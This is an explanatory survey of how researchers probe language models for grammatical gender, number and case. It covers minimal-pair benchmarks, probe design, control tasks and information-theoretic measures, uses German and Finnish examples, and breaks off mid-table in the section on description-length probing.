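# Finding grammatical gender, number and case inside language models: methods, results and limits

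## Gender, number and case, and what it means to find them in a model

Grammatical gender, number and case are properties of nouns that many languages mark by changing the forms of words. German has three genders and four cases, French has two genders, Finnish has no gender and around fifteen cases, and English marks little beyond number. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict missing or following words, produce the right forms most of the time in widely written languages, although nobody programs the rules into them. Researchers have searched inside these models for what produces the correct forms. They train small classifiers on a model's internal numbers, remove or swap parts of those numbers, and test whether their findings hold for new words and other languages.

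*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformers, the dominant type of language model, and found that 69% cover only English. English nouns have no grammatical gender, and English marks case on little more than a few pronouns (*he* and *him*), so the English-only papers can be useful for understanding number but hardly at all for gender or case.

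### Three features of nouns

Grammatical gender is a class that each noun belongs to and that other words must match. In German, the words for spoon (*der Löffel*), fork (*die Gabel*) and knife (*das Messer*) are masculine, feminine and neuter, and their meanings don't explain the difference. Words for people often follow sex, and some endings determine the gender. For example, every noun with the suffix *-chen* is neuter, even *das Mädchen*, "the girl". But for most nouns, a learner has to memorize the gender along with the word.

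Number usually has a meaning, since a speaker chooses *table* or *tables* each time according to how many there are (*scissors* is an exception). Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models using few-shot learning*, argue that gender is therefore a better test than number of whether a model forms abstract grammatical categories, because a model could infer number partly from meaning.

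Case is marking that shows a noun's role in the sentence. Finnish often uses endings where English uses prepositions: *talo* is "house", *talossa* "in the house", *talosta* "out of the house" and *taloon* "into the house". German marks case mostly on the article. In *der Hund schläft* ("the dog sleeps"), the dog is the subject, so the article is the nominative *der*. In *ich sehe den Hund* ("I see the dog"), the dog is the object, so the article changes to the accusative *den*, while the noun *Hund* stays the same.

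All three features can take part in agreement, the requirement that one word's form match a feature of another. Sukumaran and colleagues give a French example:

*La table près des lits est verte.* ("The table near the beds is green.")

*Table* is feminine and singular, so the article is *la*, the verb is *est* and the adjective is *verte*. The masculine plural *lits* is next to the verb but doesn't affect it. Correct agreement therefore depends on finding the right noun, which may not be the nearest one. In Finnish, adjectives also take the case of their noun, so "in the big house" is *isossa talossa*, with the ending *-ssa* on both words.

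Features also matter to syntax through government, where one word requires another to take a particular form but does not take that form itself. Kibort, in *Typology of grammatical features*, counts a feature as relevant to syntax if it is involved in agreement or government. The German preposition *mit* ("with") governs the dative, so "with the dog" is *mit dem Hund*. The link between case and role is loose because a verb or preposition can require a case that the noun's role alone would not predict.

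Gender, number and case come from different sources, which matters to anyone searching for them in a model. A German noun's gender belongs to the word itself, its number often shows in its ending, and its case usually depends on the rest of the sentence.

### The German definite article

The German word for "the" combines gender and case in a single short form. These are the singular articles:

| | Masculine | Neuter | Feminine |
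|---|---|---|---|
| Nominative (many subjects) | der | das | die |
| Accusative (many objects) | den | das | die |
| Dative (recipients, and after words like *mit*) | dem | dem | der |
| Genitive (possessors, among other uses) | des | des | der |

In the singular, the German definite article has six forms for twelve combinations of gender and case. *Der* serves three of them, *den* one, and each of the others two. The plural has one set of articles for all genders and reuses *die*, *den* and *der*. Linguists call it syncretism when one word form serves several combinations of features. *Der* by itself leaves both gender and case open. The gender of a singular noun narrows the options, so *der* is nominative before the masculine *Löffel* and dative or genitive before the feminine *Gabel*.

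The feminine column has the same form for nominative and accusative, but linguists still count two cases there because the masculine column has *der* and *den*. Matthew Baerman and Dunstan Brown recognise a case in a language if any of its words has a distinct form for it, according to *Case syncretism*, an entry in the online catalogue of grammatical features Grammaticon. A speaker or model that has the category "accusative" must therefore apply it to *die Gabel* even though nothing visible marks it.

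German is not unusual in having case syncretism. Baerman and Brown, in *Case Syncretism*, found that 75 of the 198 languages they sampled mark case, and 40 of those have syncretism. They place German among the 22 where the overlap includes both core cases, which mark subjects and objects, and others such as the dative.

Syncretism both hinders and helps researchers. A classifier that tells *der* from *die* inside a model may only be detecting two different words. But *der* in *der Löffel* and *der* in *mit der Gabel* are the same word with different gender and case, so any difference between them inside the model must come from context.

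### What a transformer computes

Before a transformer processes text, a separate program splits it into tokens from a fixed list. The program usually keeps common words whole and splits rarer ones into subwords, so *Löffels* ("of the spoon") might become *Löff*, *el* and *s*. The splits mostly depend on frequency and only sometimes match the boundary between a stem and its ending.

The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention computes a weight for every token available to a given position and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the vector at that position. A small network then transforms each vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the top layer's hidden states to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

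The French transformer that Sukumaran and colleagues trained is small by current standards. It has 12 layers, hidden states of 768 numbers, and one token per word. For the seven-word sentence about the table, it computes 84 hidden states, or 64,512 numbers, none of which is labelled with a term such as "feminine".

Transformers differ in which tokens each position can use. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and its relatives are bidirectional. Training hides some tokens, and the model predicts each one from the words before and after it. GPT-type models read from left to right and predict each token only from earlier ones. In the French sentence, a left-to-right model must predict *est* from the hidden state at *lits*. If it gets the verb right, information about the singular *table* must have reached the position of the plural noun *lits*.

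For German articles the difference is even larger. In *Auf dem Tisch liegt ___ Löffel* ("On the table lies ___ spoon"), a two-sided model sees *Löffel* and can fill the gap with *der*. A left-to-right model sees only *Auf dem Tisch liegt*, which fits a spoon, a fork or a knife equally well, and the article it chooses then restricts which nouns can follow. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) judged the left-hand context insufficient for predicting German articles, and added a classifier that uses both sides to their left-to-right models.

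Older results may not all apply to today's chatbots, which mostly run on left-to-right models. Graichen and colleagues found that 59% of the studies in their review use only two-sided models and 28% use only left-to-right ones.

### How well models handle agreement in their output

The standard test uses minimal pairs, two sentences that differ only in the feature under study, such as *The boys walk* and *The boys walks*. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, and guessing would score 50%.

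Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, built more than 128,000 such pairs in 101 languages. They extracted subjects with their verbs or participles from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences, and checked whether each language enforces the agreement. Plural subjects that precede their verb take a plural verb 98.9% of the time in Dutch but only 16.1% of the time in Turkish, where a singular verb is also correct. A test pair built on the Turkish pattern would penalise a model for correct Turkish, so they discarded patterns of this sort. For the rest, they replaced the verb or participle with a form of the wrong number, person or gender, and kept at most 100 pairs for each combination of conditions.

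Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, ran newer models on the benchmark. The base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, scored 99.2% in German, 99.5% in French and 97.4% in Finnish. In the 36 languages with the least text on the web, it averaged 68.6%.

The scores depend a good deal on which version of a model is tested and how. The instruction-trained version of the same Gemma model averaged 76.1% across all languages, against 85.6% for the base version. The base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability 80.9% of the time, but chose correctly only 54.5% of the time when Chen and Jumelet asked it directly which sentence was grammatical. A wrong answer to a direct question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the grammar.

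High scores on this benchmark are also less impressive than they look. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) describes it as fairly simple and notes that models with 125 million parameters, about 1/250 the size of Gemma 4 31B, average 95.8% on European languages. The pairs test only agreement between a subject and its verb or participle, not case or articles. German verbs do not vary with gender, so the 99.2% for German measures number and person agreement and has no bearing on the article table.

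Even a perfect score would not show how the model chooses the correct form. It might represent the subject as plural and match the verb to that. It might have learned that *boys* often comes before *walk*. Or it might match the verb to the nearest noun, which works as long as no other noun comes between subject and verb. Jumelet and colleagues found some signs of the last two methods. The models' margin in favour of the correct form shrank when a noun with the wrong feature stood between subject and verb, and it shrank substantially when the model assigned the whole sentence a low probability. Neither would affect a model that used only a grammatical rule. The results don't rule out a plural category that works alongside learned word associations, and output scores alone cannot separate the two.

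### Decodable, used, abstract

Looking inside the model can support three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

A feature is decodable if a probe can predict it from hidden states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on those states while the model stays frozen. To test whether a feature is decodable, they compare the probe's accuracy on examples outside its training data with what it could have scored by memorising words.

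A model uses a feature if changing that feature in its internal values changes its predictions in the expected way. Showing this requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to those values. For the French sentence, one would alter the hidden states so that *table* is encoded as masculine, leave everything else alone, and see whether *vert* becomes more probable than *verte*.

A classifier may decode a noun's gender from a model's hidden state even if the model never uses that information when it produces an article. The hidden state for *Gabel* very probably identifies the word, and a classifier that has learned enough nouns can get the gender from that. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 147 probing studies and found that 85% reported recovering syntactic information, with little variation between grammatical phenomena. But the accuracy of models' output varies clearly between phenomena,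 so successful probing is a poor guide to what models do well. Only 19% of the work in their review intervenes on the model.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) directly tested whether models with better probe scores also do better on English minimal pairs. The probes were trained to recover sentence structure, meaning which word depends on which, from 32 models. None of the three types of probe predicted accuracy to a statistically significant degree, either over the whole benchmark or on subject-verb agreement alone. These probes targeted sentence structure rather than gender or number, so the result is only a reason to be cautious about assuming that probe scores for the features discussed here predict accuracy.

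A model can use a feature without representing it abstractly. A feature is abstract if the model represents it as one category that serves many words, constructions and forms. Suppose an intervention on *Gabel* turns *die* into *der*. The model evidently uses whatever the intervention changed, but that could be a fact about one noun and one article, with separate facts stored for the adjective, the pronoun and thousands of other nouns. Evidence of abstraction has to involve some kind of transfer. For example, Sukumaran and colleagues introduced a new noun to a French model with *le* or *la*, then tested which form of an adjective the model favoured after it. A probe that keeps working on new nouns is some evidence of a shared category, but an intervention whose effect carries over to them is better evidence because it also shows use.

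The German table provides a test of whether a model has one category for gender. If it does, an intervention that turns masculine into feminine should replace *der* with *die* in the nominative, *den* with *die* in the accusative, and *dem* with *der* in the dative. If the model has only learned to swap *der* for *die*, the same intervention will also produce *die* in the dative, where the correct feminine article is *der*.

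## Training a probe to read grammatical features

The usual test of whether a feature is decodable is to train a probe on it. Training a probe is much easier than deciding what a good score means. It takes sentences with grammatical labels, a frozen model and a small classifier. *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing* (Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2021) trained its probes in about a minute per language on one graphics processor.

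### From a treebank to an accuracy score

The labels come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of treebanks (sets of annotated sentences in one language) that also supplied the MultiBLiMP test pairs. Each treebank lists every word's part of speech and grammatical features. In *mit der Gabel*, *Gabel* would be labeled feminine, singular and dative.

Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) used these treebanks in *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, the broadest survey of its time, with 247 tasks in 42 languages. Each task combines a language, a part of speech and a feature, such as the gender of French nouns. For each task, they drew 2,000 examples for training, 200 for deciding when to stop training, and 200 for testing. They dropped labels with fewer than 200 occurrences, which left 12 of the 15 Finnish noun cases, and limited the most common label to three times the frequency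 of the rarest.

They also let no target word appear in both the training and test sets. This matters most for gender, because a probe could otherwise memorise the gender of each noun. But the paper does not mention stems, so *Gabel* ("fork") may still be in one set and *Gabeln* ("forks") in the other.

Next, each sentence goes through the frozen model. Acs and colleagues used mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which use the context on both sides of a word and were each trained on text in about 100 languages. Freezing keeps the probe's training from changing the model, and it did not lower accuracy here. When they trained all of mBERT along with the classifier, training took 80 times as long and accuracy averaged 89.2%, compared with 90.4% for the frozen model.

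A word usually has several hidden states at each layer, one per subword. mBERT splits the target words in the survey into 3.1 subwords on average. Researchers who study word forms mostly use the last subword, which is where grammatical endings tend to fall in European languages. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Acs, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) found that the last subword generally works better than the first, especially in lower layers and in languages with many inflected forms. In the 2023 survey, it did better in 98% of tasks. Averaging over the subwords also does worse than using the last one. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports 82.6% with the last subword and 75.3% with the average for the multilingual model mT5. However, Shapiro and colleagues got their best results by adding up all of a word's subword vectors, so the last subword is a sensible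 default but not always the best choice.

The result also depends on the layer, and training a separate probe at each one shows where a feature is easiest to decode. Shapiro and colleagues probed every second layer of mBERT. In all seven of their languages, scores were highest at layer 6 of 12, with a decline towards the top. In the review by Graichen and colleagues, 56 studies report where probing works best, and most of them name the middle layers.

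Acs and colleagues gave their probe a weighted sum of all 12 layers and the embedding layer (the initial vectors that the model looks up for each token), with the 13 weights learned during training. Their main scores therefore describe the whole model rather than any one layer. When they probed single layers, the lowest layers scored about 10 points below the weighted sum, and the upper layers scored almost as well as the sum. They did not find the decline that Shapiro and colleagues saw in the top layers, perhaps because the two studies used different classifiers, subwords and sets of features.

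### The classifier

A linear probe has a list of weights wₖ for each label k, one weight for every number in the hidden state h, and a constant bₖ. To score a label, it multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds the constant. The scores then become probabilities:

p(k | h) = exp(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Training adjusts the weights and constants until the correct labels in the training set get the highest possible probability on average. With three genders and hidden states of 768 numbers, a linear probe has 3 × 769 = 2,307 adjustable values.

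A small neural network adds a step in between. It first computes a set of intermediate values,

r = max(0, A h + a),

where A is a table of weights, a is a list of constants, and the maximum replaces every negative value with zero. It then applies the linear formula to r instead of h. Acs and colleagues used 50 intermediate values, which brings the total to about 40,000 adjustable values.

In this invented example, a linear probe separates masculine from feminine German nouns using hidden states of only two numbers, h₁ and h₂. With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters, so a single score s is enough, and the probability of feminine is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Suppose training produces s = h₂ − h₁.

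| Noun | Gender | Used for | h₁ | h₂ | s | p(feminine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Löffel (spoon) | masculine | training | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Tisch (table) | masculine | training | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Gabel (fork) | feminine | training | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Lampe (lamp) | feminine | training | 3 | 5 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Stuhl (chair) | masculine | test | 5 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Tasse (cup) | feminine | test | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
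| Mauer (wall) | feminine | test | 5 | 4 | −1 | 0.27 |

The probe classifies all four training nouns correctly but misclassifies one of the three test nouns, *Mauer*, so its test accuracy is 67%. Separating the genders takes both h₁ and h₂, because no cut-off on either one alone divides the masculine training nouns from the feminine ones. For example, h₁ is 4 and 2 for the masculine nouns and 1 and 3 for the feminine ones.

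On a graph, this probe separates the two genders with a straight line. Suppose the masculine nouns sat at (0, 0) and (4, 4) and the feminine ones at (0, 4) and (4, 0). No straight line would separate the genders, but a network with two intermediate values could. Let r₁ = max(0, h₁ − h₂) and r₂ = max(0, h₂ − h₁). Their sum is 0 for both masculine points and 4 for both feminine ones, so the score r₁ + r₂ − 2 classifies all four correctly.

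A small network can find arrangements that a linear probe misses, but for grammatical features this has made surprisingly little difference. Acs and colleagues tried two linear probes and two larger networks. Averaged over the 247 tasks, all four scored within 0.25 points of the standard probe. A flat boundary separated whatever the probes detected about as well as a curved one did.

Shapiro and colleagues used a different linear probe, which reads all features at once and gives each label a separate yes-or-no probability. Finnish alone had 89 labels. This design suits ambiguous forms because a word can count as both masculine and feminine. After training on 800 sentences per language, the best probes had F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.97. (F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that the probe finds, and 1 is perfect.) The scores pool parts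 of speech with gender, case, tense and all the other features, so they are evidence that a lot of grammar can be decoded at once, but little evidence about any one feature.

### Results for nouns in the 2023 survey

Acs and colleagues compared the two models with two simpler systems. One is a character-based network, which goes through the sentence letter by letter and learns from nothing but the 2,000 training examples. The other is fastText, a set of word vectors built from sequences of letters in a large amount of text. It gives a word the same vector in every sentence, and the probe on top of it is the same kind of small network. These are the average accuracies for nouns, in percent:

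| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character-based network | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 88.8 | 91.4 | 78.9 | 72.7 |
| Gender | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.9 | 80.9 |
| Number | 93.5 | 95.1 | 88.9 | 90.1 |

Scores in the first two columns are hard to compare between features, because number is usually a choice between two labels, while the Hungarian case task has 18. The sets of languages also differ, since many languages have number but no gender. The columns therefore don't show that models know number best. Comparing scores along each row is more informative. For number, fastText comes within 3.4 points of mBERT without any information about the sentence, so most of what the probe finds could come from the spelling of the noun. For case, the difference is 16.1 points, which makes sense because a noun form that serves several cases has only one fastText vector.

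For gender, mBERT's advantage over fastText is intermediate on nouns but nearly disappears on verbs. In languages that mark gender on verbs, mBERT scored 88.0% and fastText 87.0%. A reader who saw only the 88.0% might well take it as evidence that mBERT acquired grammatical knowledge in training.

Across all 247 tasks, mBERT averaged 90.4%, XLM-RoBERTa 91.8%, the character-based network 85.0% and fastText 83.3%. The character-based network beat mBERT or XLM-RoBERTa in only eight tasks. The two language models were furthest ahead on case and gender in Slavic languages, which have three genders, six to eight cases and a lot of syncretism. Acs and colleagues suggest that 2,000 examples are too few to learn such a system from scratch, whereas the language models had already been trained on far more text that uses it.

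Probes did less well on some tasks. They scored only 71.2% on the gender of Irish nouns with mBERT and 72.4% with XLM-RoBERTa, and averaged about 76% on the gender of proper names across languages. Scores also rise with the amount of training data for the probe, so a figure like 87.2% depends on the classifier and its 2,000 training examples as well as on the language model.

### Untrained models and hidden words

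If a probe reads grammar that a model learned from text, it should fail on an untrained model. Acs and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of both models with random numbers and training the same probes on them. Always guessing the most common label would score 41.0% on average.

| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 90.4 | 91.8 |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5 | 74.7 |
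| Entirely random | 67.0 | 70.1 |

Probes on a randomly initialised mBERT achieve slightly more than half of the trained model's lead over guessing. The random weights contain no grammar, but the model still gives each subword its own vector, and the probe can learn which vectors go with which labels. If the tokenizer splits off the endings of Finnish *talossa* and *metsässä* ("in the forest"), the probe can learn an ending from one word and use it to label the other, even when the training and test sets share no target words. Acs and colleagues also found that masking or shuffling the other words changed the results on random models by less than one point, which is consistent with these probes relying only on the identity of the target word.

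In the trained embedding layer, a token's vector contains no information from the neighbouring words, yet the probe scored 80.0% on mBERT and 82.2% on XLM-RoBERTa. The layers above, which combine the word with its context, add about ten points.

Masking the target word removes its spelling altogether. In *Then he ripped open Hermione's letter and read it out loud*, a probe for the tense of *read* would get only the hidden state at a mask in the place of the verb. Acs and colleagues trained and tested new probes under this and several other conditions:

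| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa | Character-based network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sentence | 90.4 | 91.8 | 85.0 |
| Target word masked | 75.8 | 80.0 | 60.2 |
| Two words before the target masked | 88.4 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| Two words after the target masked | 89.1 | 90.9 | 85.1 |
| Two words on each side masked | 86.0 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| Words in random order | 84.6 | 86.1 | 83.4 |

The row for the masked target is better evidence of learned grammar than the full-sentence scores. XLM-RoBERTa leads the character-based network by 6.8 points with the full sentence and by 19.8 with the target hidden. The trained models can evidently infer a good deal about a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and 2,000 examples are not enough to learn to do this. It's still unclear exactly what the probe detects at the mask. If the article *la* comes before a missing French noun, the hidden state may encode that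 the noun is feminine, or only that the previous word was *la*.

*Morph Call* (Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova, 2021) masked words in English, French, German and Russian and tested whether probes could tell if the missing word has a given feature at all. Probes on XLM-RoBERTa were right almost 70% of the time. When the words were visible, counts of letter sequences and subwords were enough to do well at the same task, so spelling again explains much of the success.

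Context contributes more in some languages than in others. In Uralic languages such as Finnish, masking the neighbouring words hardly affects the probes for case, since the noun's ending usually shows its case. In Hindi and Urdu, masking the two words after the target word lowers accuracy on case by more than a fifth.

Acs and colleagues measured this position by position by masking every possible combination of nine positions at and around the target word, which took 512 experiments per task. They then calculated how much accuracy each position adds on average when it is visible (its Shapley value). For XLM-RoBERTa, the target word accounts for 54% of the gain over a completely masked sentence, the words before it 27% and the words after it 19%. But when the probe predicts the case of Hindi nouns, 68% comes from the next word alone. Hindi nouns take the oblique case only when a postposition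 governs them, and a postposition follows its noun, so a probe that only detects the postposition would appear to read case.

### How few numbers carry a feature

The probes so far receive the whole hidden state. Researchers use intrinsic probing to find which of its numbers, or dimensions, a probe needs and how few are enough. Trying every subset of 768 dimensions would require training 2⁷⁶⁸ probes. A greedy search, which adds the most helpful dimension at each step, still requires more than 37,000 probes to choose 50 dimensions for one feature.

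Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, found a way to train only once. For each label v, such as "feminine", their probe describes the hidden states as a bell-shaped cloud (a multivariate Gaussian) with a centre μᵥ and a table Σᵥ that records how the dimensions vary together. It then compares how well a hidden state fits each cloud:

p(v | h) ∝ p(v) · N(h; μᵥ, Σᵥ)

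Here p(v) is the frequency of the label v, and N is the density at h of the Gaussian with mean μᵥ and covariance Σᵥ. Dropping a dimension only requires deleting its entry from μᵥ and its row and column from Σᵥ. The remaining entries correctly describe the other dimensions, so the probe doesn't need retraining, which makes the greedy search fast.

They preferred mutual information to accuracy as a measure, and the Latin results show why. The probes averaged just over 65% accuracy on Latin, barely better than the 65% achieved by always choosing the most common label. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the label before looking at the hidden state minus the uncertainty afterwards. With two equally common labels, the original uncertainty is one bit, so if 0.3 bits remain afterwards, the mutual information is 0.7 bits. Dividing by the original uncertainty puts every feature on a scale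 from 0, meaning no information, to 1, meaning complete certainty, and the result for Latin was close to 0.

The study covered 36 languages and compared the last layer of mBERT with fastText. On average, about 35 of mBERT's 768 dimensions were enough to read a feature, and further ones added little. About 10 were enough for fastText. With the best 50 dimensions of each, mBERT held more information than fastText about gender, number and animacy, but less about every other feature, including case.

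The result for case seems at odds with the 2023 survey, where mBERT beat fastText by 16 points on the case of nouns. Differences in method could explain this. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used only the last layer and averaged over the subwords of each word, which probably dilutes the information from the endings that mark case. Their probe also assumes that the representations are normally distributed, but often they aren't. When they plotted case for five languages, the estimated information began to fall after a certain number of dimensions. Adding a dimension can't reduce the true information, so the probe must have caused the drop.

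Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, replaced the Gaussian probe with a linear classifier. They trained it on randomly drawn subsets of dimensions, with the rest set to zero, so that one classifier would work for any subset. They tested 29 language-feature pairs across six languages. With all 768 dimensions, the Gaussian probe's average estimate was −1,067 on a scale that should run from 0 to 1, because it assigned very high probability to wrong answers. The linear probe's average was 0.71.

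They also measured how much information random sets of dimensions hold. Ten random dimensions gave an average of 0.04, 100 gave 0.31, and 250 gave 0.54. A random third of the hidden state thus holds about three quarters of what the probe can extract from the whole. A few well-chosen dimensions may be enough to read a feature, but the model also encodes it in many others. Deleting the 35 best dimensions to remove gender from a model would therefore probably leave much of it behind.

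For gender, the probe extracted more information in Arabic and Portuguese, which have two genders, than in Russian and Polish, which have three (counting neuter). The information was also spread over more dimensions in the languages with three genders. For number, the 30 most informative dimensions overlapped between Russian, Polish, Portuguese, English and Arabic more than chance would explain. For case, the overlap between Russian and Polish was significant. A probe can decode number and case from these shared dimensions, but the overlaps don't show whether the model uses them.

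### Which models and languages the evidence covers

Most of these results come from mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, and the wider literature on syntax is similarly narrow. Graichen and colleagues collected 3,074 results up to July 2025. BERT accounts for 30% of them, and BERT with its variants for 58%. Two thirds of the studies test only monolingual models, and 91% of the articles include English. Inflection seems to be decodable from newer models too. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) could read it with linear probes at nearly every depth of 25 models, most of them left-to-right.

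The survey by Acs and colleagues covers a much broader range of languages, but it is also weighted towards European ones. Almost a third of its tasks are in Slavic languages, and it omits Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese because their treebanks had too few usable labels.

Probing has become less common in recent years. Graichen and colleagues count 27 probing studies of bidirectional models in 2022 and 11 in 2023. They link the drop to a 2022 critique by Yonatan Belinkov, who argued that a probe's accuracy often reflects the classifier or the dataset more than the model.

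## Is the probe reading the model or learning the task itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its accuracy may come from the labels and not from the language model. If *Gabel* ("fork") appears thirty times in the training set, always labelled "feminine", the probe can label it correctly the next time just by recognising the word. A correct label would then not show whether the hidden states of *Gabel* have anything in common with those of other feminine nouns.

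### Random labels for the same words

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed to measure how much a probe can memorise by giving it a task with no other solution. They keep the sentences, the hidden states and the design of the probe, but replace the real labels with random ones. Each word type (each distinct word form) gets one random label, which it keeps in every sentence. They call this a control task. Nothing but chance connects the words that share a label, so the probe has to learn the labels word by word. Subtracting gives the probe's selectivity:

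selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, it probably relies on something that words with the same real label share.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on English parts of speech, with 45 labels. The language model was ELMo, which came out in 2018, shortly before BERT, and is not a transformer. The accuracies are in percent:

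| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 intermediate values | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 intermediate values | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network is a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real labels, but its selectivity is more than 20 points lower. Even the linear probe memorises a good deal. Cutting the network down to 10 intermediate values restores much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off values during training, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

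Selectivity can also change which hidden states look best. The linear probe's selectivity was 20.6 on an untrained network and 31.4 on ELMo's second layer, although its accuracy was nearly the same on both (96.3% and 96.6%). Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo had learned almost nothing about parts of speech. Selectivity is higher on ELMo because words are harder to recognise in its second layer, so the probe has to rely on other information.

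### A larger probe on an invented gender task

Suppose two probes have to tell masculine from feminine German nouns, and the two genders are equally common. The test set has 100 nouns in context, 90 of which also appear in the training set. The control task assigns each noun in the vocabulary a gender by coin toss. In this example, it labels *Löffel* ("spoon") feminine, and *Tisch* ("table") and *Gabel* ("fork") masculine.

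| | Small probe | Large probe |
|---|---|---|
| Real gender, nouns seen in training | 83 of 90 | 88 of 90 |
| Real gender, new nouns | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| **Accuracy on real gender** | 92% | 94% |
| Random labels, nouns seen in training | 55 of 90 | 85 of 90 |
| Random labels, new nouns | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| **Accuracy on random labels** | 60% | 90% |
| **Selectivity** | 32 | 4 |

The large probe is more accurate overall than the small one, but only because of nouns it was trained on. On new nouns it does little better than guessing. The small probe is much better evidence that the hidden states group nouns by gender.

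Gender is an awkward feature for control tasks. In a control task, the label depends only on the word. This is also true of German gender, because a noun has the same gender in practically every sentence, whereas part of speech can vary (*love* can be a noun or a verb). Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, point out that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table that returns the label a word had in training, or the most common label if the word is new. In the example above, a lookup table would average 95% on both the random labels and real gender, beating both probes without using any hidden states.

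### Keeping the nouns apart

The obvious remedy is to test the probe only on words it has never seen, as the survey of 247 tasks does. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), which also covers number and case, splits its treebanks more strictly, by dictionary form, so that *Gabel* and its plural *Gabeln* always go into the same set.

A second option is to keep both seen and unseen nouns in the test set and compare the probe's accuracy on each. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures memorisation by subtracting accuracy on unseen words from accuracy on seen words. In the invented example, the difference is 2 points for the small probe and 38 for the large one. Shapiro and colleagues made a similar comparison and suspected that larger training sets had led some of their multilingual probes to memorise more words.

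When the training and test sets share no words, the control task measures little, because a probe can't predict the random label of a word it hasn't seen. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes probes that predict statistics of short word sequences, with no sequence in both sets. The control probes did worse than always guessing the average, so their scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

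In the same study, selectivity was negative for two properties of sentence structure, including the distance between a word and the word it depends on. These properties vary with the sentence, so the probes could memorise a random label for each word more easily than they could predict the true value. German case also often depends more on the sentence than on the noun, so a probe for case could have low selectivity even if the model encodes case well.

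Accuracy on random labels may depend on the model's hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced the classifier with a trained prompt, which in other tests seemed the least able to learn a task on its own. The prompt still got 74.48% of the random part-of-speech labels right. If hidden states identify words, they already contain most of what a control task requires, and the probe needs to add less than Hewitt and Liang assumed.

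### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. Alice has the hidden states and the labels, and Bob has only the hidden states. With two equally common genders and no probe, each label costs Alice one bit. If they share a probe that gives the correct label yᵢ a probability p(yᵢ | hᵢ), the cost of all the labels is

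L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

In the previous section's invented example with two-number hidden states, the probe gave *Tasse* ("cup") a probability of 0.88 of being feminine, so encoding that label takes 0.18 bits. It gave *Mauer* ("wall") only 0.27, so encoding that label takes 1.89 bits, more than stating the gender without the probe.

Bob doesn't start with Alice's trained probe, so the bits needed to get it to him must also be counted. Voita and Titov do this in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights along with the labels, using fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little. A probe that needs many precise weights therefore takes many bits to send.

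In the online code, Alice sends no weights. She sends a first block of labels at full price. She and Bob each train the same probe on that block, from the same starting values, and she uses it to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until Bob has all the labels. Here is an invented case with 800 gender labels:

| Labels in block | Bits per real label | Bits per random label |
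|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Total bits** | **290** | **490** |

Given enough examples, the probe might become equally accurate on real gender and random labels. But it learns the pattern in real gender early, whereas it can't predict a noun's random label until it has seen that noun, so the random labels take more bits to send.

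Voita and Titov applied both codes to the ELMo experiment, with a network that has two steps of 1,000 intermediate values each. These are their results with the variational code:

| | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Kilobits, real labels | Kilobits, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (no context) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
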